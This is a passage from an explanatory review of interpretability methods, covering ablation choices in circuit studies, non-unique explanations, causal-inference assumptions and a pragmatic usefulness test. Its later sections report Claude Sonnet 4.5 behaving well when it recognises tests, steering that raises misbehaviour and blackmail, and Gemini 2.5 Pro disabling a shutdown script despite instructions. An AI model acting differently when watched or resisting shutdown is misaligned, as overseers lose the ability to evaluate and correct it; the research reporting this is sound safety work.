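Miller and colleagues suggest that an average over very few prompts still favours particular wrong names, whereas a larger average only removes information. They suspect that the original average covered few prompts by accident, because the public code divides the requested number among the sentence templates. The size of the averaging set differs from the other choices because nobody wants to know how a circuit performs with a badly estimated average, and using more prompts improves the estimate.

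A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both averages are 3, so dividing them gives 100%. The percentages for the two prompts are 200% and 80%, which average 140%.

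On the real prompts, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Miller and colleagues consider this the more natural measure, but a few extreme prompts can dominate the average. If the full model barely distinguishes the two names, with a logit difference of 0.01, a circuit with a logit difference of 1 scores 10,000%. Some of their prompts did score above 10,000%.

Dividing the averages avoids this but hides how badly the circuit fits individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and few prompts scored close to 100%. An average near 100% can come from overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. This variation may be the most damaging of the IOI results, because Wang and colleagues' account of the mechanism gives no reason for the circuit to fit one prompt much better than another.

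### Zero, average and resampled values

Miller and colleagues found a case in which mean ablation and resampling give completely different results, even though both, unlike zero ablation, keep what the chosen prompts have in common. Neel Nanda and colleagues had identified a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The circuit could still tell the sports apart with average values everywhere outside it, but with resampled values it never gave the right sport the highest logit of the three.

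Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and mean-ablating the whole model gives about the same accuracy. Resampling can give 0% because each replacement value comes from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit can find the answer without help, whereas resampling tests whether it can do so while the rest of the network supports a wrong answer. Neither result refutes the original study, whose aim was to locate factual recall, not a complete circuit. Ablating the circuit itself with either kind of value destroys the behaviour.

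A reader of the LessWrong post described the difference using a function $f(x, y)$, the output when the circuit has its clean values $x$ and the rest of the network has values $y$ from other prompts. Mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$, whereas averaging over many resampled runs estimates $\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$. The two are equal if $f$ is linear in $y$, but transformers are not linear. For example, if $f(x, y) = x + y^2$ and $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, mean ablation gives $x$ and every resampled run gives $x + 1$.

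Mean ablation also gave much higher scores than resampling when Miller and colleagues ablated the edges of a circuit for docstring completion, the task of completing parameter names in the documentation of Python functions. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who discovered the circuit, had ablated nodes with resampled values. In their test, the circuit chose the right name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues took account of the token positions in the circuit's description, the scores fell sharply.

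Mean ablation is sometimes the harder test, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows. The study trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and normally tests the resulting circuits by sending values from a corrupted prompt along all the other edges. When those edges carried average values instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, although one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that survived a change of ablation generally kept most of the network, as one would expect if each additional ablated edge adds to the disturbance.

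Some conclusions are less sensitive to the type of ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation. The granularity of the circuits made a much larger difference. For circuits of heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. For circuits of MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Circuits therefore appear specific to tasks when they are made of neurons, but not when they are made of heads and whole MLPs.

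Those figures come from one method of selecting a circuit's parts. Li and Subramani also tried a second method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

### A compiled model with a known program

In GPT-2 small, nobody knows the right circuit independently of the experiments. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One of these models, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs the proportion of x's so far at each position. For "y, x, z, x, w" the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

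This transformer uses only two of its parts. An MLP marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages those marks over the positions so far. The head requires each token's position, which it gets through an edge directly from the input. That edge also carries each character's identity, which the head doesn't use.

If a researcher zero-ablates the edge, the position information disappears and the model fails, so by this test the edge belongs to the circuit. With resampling, the researcher instead replaces the edge's value with its value on another string, such as "z, w, w, y, x". The fourth token is still in fourth place, so the head receives the same position information. The output does not change, so by this test the edge does not belong to the circuit.

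This difference had already caused a misleading result. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues used compiled models to test three automated methods for finding circuits. One was their own, ACDC, which goes through the edges one by one and discards those whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. They defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the methods searched by resampling or an approximation of it. Two of the methods also ablated nodes, although the correct circuit was defined as a list of edges. These mismatches made all three methods appear to make mistakes.

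Miller and colleagues used resampling to redefine the correct circuit and adapted those two methods to ablate edges. All three methods then recovered this circuit perfectly, both in X-Proportion and in a second compiled model that reverses a sequence. The earlier scores had measured a mismatch between two definitions of the circuit.

Zero ablation also produces larger circuits in a trained model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 with the same threshold and two kinds of ablation. ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when the discarded edges carried values from corrupted prompts, and 2,195 when they carried zeros. Some of the extra edges may carry information that all IOI prompts share, like the position edge in X-Proportion. But the larger circuits were also slightly less accurate (87.5% compared with 90.75%), so other extra edges may only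 compensate for the damage the zeros do.

The compiled model supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that circuits are relative to methods. Both circuits are compatible with the same program, and nobody disputes that the edge carries positions and that the head uses them. The choice of ablation affects whether that edge counts as part of the task or the background, but not whether the network uses it.

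### Many explanations for one network

Even with a fixed test, there may be more than one answer. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and modelling assumptions determine a unique value for each of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, making it small enough to search exhaustively.

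They first ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each of the 85 as a set of logic gates, working from the inputs to the output. For each neuron, they listed every way of splitting its activations into 0s and 1s that corresponds to a gate.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the dividing line between false and true is at 0.5, and an AND gate if it is at 1.5. These choices multiply across neurons, and the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

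Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite order, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry it out. They tested two algorithms for XOR, which can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' intermediate steps to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the score that DAS is designed to maximise. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

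These counts overstate the disagreement. Someone who describes the neuron in the example as adding its two inputs doesn't have to choose between OR and AND. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller circuits with unnecessary parts attached. But preferring small circuits does not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so neither is simpler.

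Niels and Iván show in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* that a circuit can meet Wang and colleagues' formal definitions of faithful, complete and minimal while containing a smaller circuit that also meets all three.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more than four tasks, so the counts from small networks do not predict how many interpretations it will have for any one task.

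Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for one IOI circuit and then for an alternative, adding a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one on 100% of prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. The test does not establish that, because it measures what each circuit can do with the rest of the network switched off.

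They also found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7 and then to the output. Wang and colleagues classed 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The three edges don't determine where the head attends, so it probably attends evenly to the whole sentence and lowers the logit of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the answer by simply counting how often each name occurs, but it still scores highly on a metric that compares only the two names.

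Repeated searches find different circuits in other models as well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, three runs of ACDC on Pythia-1.4B, each using a fresh sample of the same kind of input, produced circuits that shared only 21% to 27% of their edges. The circuits still worked about equally well on one another's test data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable, so different circuits are not always equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

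Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model, and that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions. If the claim is only that 26 heads can do most of a task, other heads may be able to do it too. A second explanation is harder to accept if the claim is that GPT-2 small uses those heads to do the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who believes a network has one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

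### Whether a precise question has a correct ablation

A reader of Miller and colleagues' post replied that the ablation seems arbitrary only because the question is vague, and that a sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation. For example, the reader argued, a researcher should use zero ablation to find out what would reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues agreed and said this was what they had meant by writing that the ablation determines the task.

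Their example is whether the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next. They recommended zero ablation if the circuit should include this mechanism and mean ablation if the mechanism is assumed. The reader pointed out that mean ablation using an average over general web text would remove the mechanism too, and they accepted that their wording had been imprecise. The choice of reference prompts therefore matters more here than the choice between zeros and averages.

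*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) works out one precise question in full. It measures how well a model could still perform if a component provided no information about the current input. The method replaces the component's output $A(x)$ with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss on } x \text{ when } A(x) \text{ is replaced by } a\big]$$

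Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$. A value drawn at random from unrelated inputs cannot either, because its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. There is no formula for $a^*$, but gradient descent finds good approximations. The resulting measure of importance is unique once a researcher has fixed the component, the inputs and the loss.

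Stating the question precisely explains many of the discrepancies that Miller and colleagues found. The two X-Proportion circuits address different questions, as do the two tests of the sports circuit. The choice between nodes and edges hardly raises a philosophical question, since Miller and colleagues say that a circuit described as edges should be tested on edges.

The reply is less useful to someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small performs IOI, because that question does not specify an ablation. The researcher has to replace it with a narrower question, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which one was chosen. The reply also does not explain away the variation across individual prompts, which appears even when every methodological choice is fixed.

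Specifying the method does not make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues specified the network, the inputs, the ablation and the pass mark, and 85 circuits still passed. A more demanding metric can make the resulting circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, from several random starting points. When the circuits only had to get the IOI answer right, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the figure was 34%.

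## The view that causal claims need stated assumptions

Stating the question precisely determines which ablation a researcher should use, but several explanations may still pass the resulting test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore want researchers to state the exact quantity they mean to measure, the interventions their claim covers, and the explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence.

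### Estimands and identification

Joshi and colleagues take their terms from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that an experiment is meant to measure. For IOI, it could be the average change in logit difference on sentences from the 15 templates when a researcher replaces the output of head 9.6 with its average over three-name prompts. "How important is head 9.6?" is not an estimand, because it does not specify the replacement value, the prompts or the metric. The *intervention class* is the set of changes that the claim covers, and the *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

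Whether an answer is identifiable depends on the estimand, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched, 85 subnetworks passed the same test. Any one of them is enough to show that a small part of the network can compute XOR alone, but the test does not show which of them the full network relies on. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out one causal claim.

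More data of the same kind may not settle what a direction in a network represents. Suppose that every positive review in a data set is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. No number of these reviews can show whether a direction represents sentiment or topic, but a few negative film reviews could. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

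The members of an equivalence class can be compatible. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, pointing out that biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. How far a researcher needs to narrow the class depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may only require finding a subspace that contains several related concepts, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating them.

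### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around refusal.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
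|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at a layer predict refusal? | Someone can decode refusal from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

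An associational study compares $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$, where $y$ is refusal and $h$ is the internal state. An interventional study compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$, where *do* means that the researcher set the state to $\tilde{h}$ instead of waiting for it to occur.

Suppose that the harmful prompts in a test set also tend to be rude, and that a layer encodes rudeness. A *probe* (a small classifier trained on activations) could use that layer to predict refusal even if rudeness has no effect on whether the model refuses. In that case, overwriting the rudeness information in the layer would leave the refusals unchanged. If the refusals did change, the researcher would have found one way to influence them, but intervening on other layers might work just as well.

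Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps. The researcher infers the unobserved conditions behind what happened, changes the variable of interest, and then works out the new outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, and that most interpretability claims described as counterfactual are therefore interventional.

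This argument is more convincing for patients than for networks. A patient who took a drug cannot go back and not take it, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt and change a single activation. As Asiaee points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), nothing inside the network is random once the input and the intervention are fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that necessity requires counterfactual evidence, and they define it by whether the output for a particular prompt would change if a component were set to zero, which a researcher can check with one extra run.

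The difficulty does arise when the claim is about a concept such as honesty. To work out what a model would have written if it had been honest, a researcher has to know which activations would have been different, and rerunning the model does not provide that information.

Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often researchers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. They took 186 claims from 50 papers, chosen to cover the main methods, and compared the level of each method with the level of the wording. The wording was stronger for 53.5% of the claims. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result with "encodes" or "the circuit".

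That percentage depends heavily on which model does the coding. Claude Opus 4.5 produced it, with human oversight. When seven language models, including Opus, classified the same claims using a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus gave 41.9%. The coding rules classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer researchers classifies it as associational. A researcher who followed the checklist could therefore still count as overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the figure as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable.

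### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026) make a related complaint, "validation is not identification", in a separate paper also shortened to *Position*. A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures what changed when a researcher intervened. Researchers need identification assumptions to conclude that the change points to one mechanism and not another. Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind four families of methods.

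| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components account for every causal pathway. Patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. The metric captures the behaviour in question. |
| Sparse autoencoders | The learned features are the model's own, and not one of many equally good sets. They do not divide into simpler features. Each represents one concept. No feature that matters is missing. |
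| Causal abstraction, including DAS | The match between the network and a simpler algorithm survives intervention. The search finds real matches and not statistical artefacts. |
| Probing with ablation | A few neurons or a small subspace hold the concept. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects the concept. |

Some causal claims need only some of the assumptions in their row. A researcher who claims only that head 9.6 affects the answer does not have to assume that the chosen heads account for every pathway, but one who claims to have found the whole mechanism does. Similarly, a researcher can show that adding an SAE feature changes a model's behaviour without assuming that the features are the model's own. That assumption is open to question because the features can change with the size of the SAE.

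The clearest example of Lin and Liu's point may be in the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. A reader who looked only at faithfulness would prefer the simpler circuit.

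Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from each circuit and from the full model. When they chose the heads at random or removed a whole class at once, the full model performed much better than the simpler circuit, so that circuit was clearly missing something the model can use. The 26-head circuit passed those tests, even though it had scored worse than the simpler circuit on faithfulness.

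### The disclosure audit

Lin and Liu audited ten papers to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a dedicated section on them, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state them. Lin and Liu judged that five papers used a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and that three more did so in part. The other two were Makelov and colleagues' paper on subspace patching and Marc Canby and colleagues' study of causal probing, both of which set out to expose failures of validation.

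Lin and Liu do not present the counts as estimates for the whole field, because they chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding.

In a second audit, two coders checked 30 papers but saw only each paper's title, abstract and details such as its venue and year. They found no dedicated section in any of the papers, which Lin and Liu call a robust finding. But such a section would be in the body of a paper, which the coders did not see, so they would probably have reported the same result even if many of the papers had one.

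The coders also disagreed about disclosure, giving the same code to 57% of the papers. Their kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu argue that this supports their case because it suggests that papers state their assumptions unclearly. But unclear coding rules would produce the same disagreement, and so would judging a paper's assumptions from its abstract. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that used validation in place of identification, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

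Some of the audit's descriptions do not match the original papers. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit alone has 26. They also criticise Wang and colleagues for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, which was published a year after Wang and colleagues' paper.

Wang and colleagues had themselves found parallel pathways, the Backup Name Movers. They made completeness a formal criterion, and only their hardest search, which built up sets of heads one at a time to find the worst case, exposed large failures. They also listed checks that they had omitted for lack of time. Although they did not present completeness as an assumption behind their claim, they tested it and reported that the circuit failed.

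The audit is also unfair to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). Lin and Liu say that Huang and colleagues ablated single neurons in GPT-2 XL and assumed that neurons were the right causal units. But Huang and colleagues were testing explanations of individual neurons that other researchers had generated with GPT-4. They checked whether each neuron activated on all and only the texts that refer to the proposed concept, and whether it played a causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect, and Huang and colleagues end by questioning whether neurons are the best level of analysis.

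The audit suggests that readers of ten papers, including some of the field's best known, have to piece together the identification assumptions from the experiments and caveats. That can make results hard to compare. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct but not comparable.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

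Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) is Asiaee's statistical method for reporting intervention experiments. It requires the researcher to write down the estimand as an average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, $Y$ is the recovery score clipped to this range. Clipping changes the quantity. If half the prompts recover 150% and half recover 50%, the ordinary average is 100% but the clipped average is 75%.

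A researcher can only estimate $\theta$ from a limited number of runs. If $\hat{\theta}_n$ is the average score over $n$ independent runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\hat{\theta}_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.03. The formula is valid only if the researcher chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the result after every 100 runs and stops when it looks good is more likely to get a good result by chance. CIF therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are sequences of intervals such that, with 95% probability, every interval contains the true value, however often the researcher checks. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 runs to about 0.07.

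A second version narrows the margin again by treating each possible value of $\theta$ as a bet. For example, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the scores will not average 0.90. If 0.90 is the true average, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The researcher can reject any value against which the gambler reaches $20. The gambler gets there quickly when the scores vary little. On IOI, the margin at 2,000 runs was about 0.005.

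Asiaee tested sets of heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations in corrupted runs. A set is certified at 0.90 once the lower end of its interval reaches 0.90.

| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 | Runs to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

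The three-head set consists of Name Movers, and it reaches 0.90 almost as quickly as the 13-head set. The other heads may still matter, because the last step of a circuit can pass a denoising test on its own. Ablating the Name Movers, by contrast, barely changed the logit difference. More runs would make both results more precise but would not show which better describes how much the model depends on the Name Movers.

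Another experiment shows how much the choice of $\Pi$ can matter. Asiaee simplified a network that classifies handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swaps some of those units' activations between images, in both the original and the simplified network, and checks whether the two networks still give the same answer. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. The choice of metric also mattered at the 50% setting. In one comparison, fidelity was 0.674 when the score depended only on the predicted digit and 0.578 when it depended on all the probabilities, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

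CIF does fix some statistical problems that disclosure alone would not. A researcher who calculates a separate 95% interval for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads should expect up to seven of them to miss the true value, and picking the head with the best score favours heads that scored well by chance. As one remedy, Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error among the heads. Asiaee states that these fixes concern how accurately a researcher has estimated the chosen quantity, not whether that quantity identifies the mechanism.

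### Whether disclosure makes an assumption testable

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, authors would number the assumptions and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. For each core assumption, they would have to provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues also covers which alternatives remain and where the claim stops applying.

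One objection is that stating assumptions adds paperwork, since writing "we assume that patching does not activate other pathways" doesn't help a reader judge whether that is true. Lin and Liu expect some authors to paste in standard text, and reply that reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work or make publication harder, and that a narrow claim with a clear scope contributes more than a broad one that goes beyond its evidence.

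These replies only partly answer the objection. Authors can follow Lin and Liu's rules by naming a finding that would count against an assumption, without looking for it. Some assumptions also take too much computation to test in full. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could not check every one for completeness.

However, they could search for subsets that would refute it, and they found several. They knew what to look for because they had defined completeness precisely, which is the best argument for stating assumptions. Lin and Liu want the field to follow econometrics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Economists still disagree, but critics have specific assumptions to attack. Interpretability researchers can follow up such criticism more easily than most economists, because they can rerun the same network with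 a different intervention.

Disclosure also does little if readers ignore it. Wang and colleagues published the failed completeness test alongside the 87% faithfulness score, but people usually quote the score. Researchers could avoid the issue by making no causal claim, and Lin and Liu would exempt such papers from their rules. Joshi and colleagues are less willing to accept usefulness in place of identification. They argue that success on one task is a reason to expect success on another only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the first task and fail on the second.

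## The view that usefulness should be the test

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers are more willing than Joshi and colleagues to settle for usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, the DeepMind researchers announced that they had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now choose components and methods by how much they help with a practical problem, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden goal.

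Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy both helped write the post. Nanda co-wrote the patching guides that much of the careful view is based on, and Conmy led the work on ACDC. The group's wider aim is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to turn out well, and they want their research to be useful within about ten years.

### Why the team gave up on complete explanations

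Some of their reasons are familiar from GPT-2 small. Networks compensate for ablated components, as the Backup Name Movers do, so an ablation rarely gives a clean measurement. Networks also represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. SAEs were supposed to separate them, but the reconstructed activations still contain substantial errors. Newer models are harder still to study because they write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single decision can depend on many runs of the network.

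Google DeepMind suspects that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics. The IOI circuit would fit this description, since it reproduces most of the model's average logit difference but matches the model badly on individual prompts.

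The team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it by what it lets people do. It does not want everyone to stop reverse-engineering.

### Proxy tasks

The team starts from a *North Star*, a goal whose achievement would be a real step towards making advanced AI safe. Researchers usually can't test it directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a *proxy task* that they can measure now. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

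Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by *steering* the model, which means adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it runs:

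$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction associated with being tested, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lindsey's team derived $v$ from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted $v$, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAE features did no better than this simple vector, although researchers had worked on SAEs for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

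The component in this experiment was a direction, the perturbation was subtracting it, and the response was the rate of misbehaviour. None of these choices required a theory of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. On the pragmatic view, a component is good if using it works, and the response should be an outcome that somebody needs to know about, which the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" usually is not.

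However, the vector might contain some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says that researchers have to check for it. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more. A researcher who tried many vectors and kept the one with the highest rate of misbehaviour would therefore be selecting for the result. It is safer to choose a vector by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, and only then measure behaviour.

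Proxy tasks can also test understanding. If a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests, and anyone can check whether it does. The team distrusts evidence that makes sense only within interpretability. It prefers a finding that steering with a vector built from test-related prompts increases blackmail over a claim that an SAE feature is "causally meaningful" and looks like awareness of being tested.

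### Simple methods first

The team recommends first trying the methods that take the least effort, even if they don't involve the network's internals. In one of the team's projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems after being told that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

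The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. They considered this sufficient and did no patching. Google DeepMind says it no longer thinks that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous.

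### The test of sparse autoencoders

The team adopted this position partly because it was disappointed with its own work. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be, or what a more accurate one would be useful for.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team tried SAEs on a practical task, which was to detect prompts whose author wants to do harm. They took activations from layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and compared two kinds of probe:

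$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad p_{\text{sparse}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} u_i f_i + c\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The linear probe can use every number in the activation $h$, whereas the sparse probe can use only the SAE features in a small set $S$. The researchers expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts. They thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

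They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other data sets, with different jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless requests that looked harmful. Some training prompts, for example, were requests to count the words in a harmful text, and some test prompts were requests to repeat such a text in capitals.

The metric was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

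Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations, rather than on a few of its features. On familiar prompts, these probes scored less than 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chat data. This suggests that the SAE discards information that matters mostly for new kinds of prompt, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed almost all of this loss.

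The result does not show what is wrong with SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, which would give a sparse probe no advantage. The researchers were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the linear probe. This uncertainty matters less to a pragmatist than it would to Joshi and colleagues, because the linear probe is the better tool for this task whichever explanation is right.

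SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless data. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

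Smith and colleagues say their probing results alone would not have changed the team's direction. Other groups had reported similar failures when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models trained to deceive and models that reason at length.

It kept SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one project it supervised, researchers studying hallucination came across features that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to a simple question.

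### Anthropic's change of priorities

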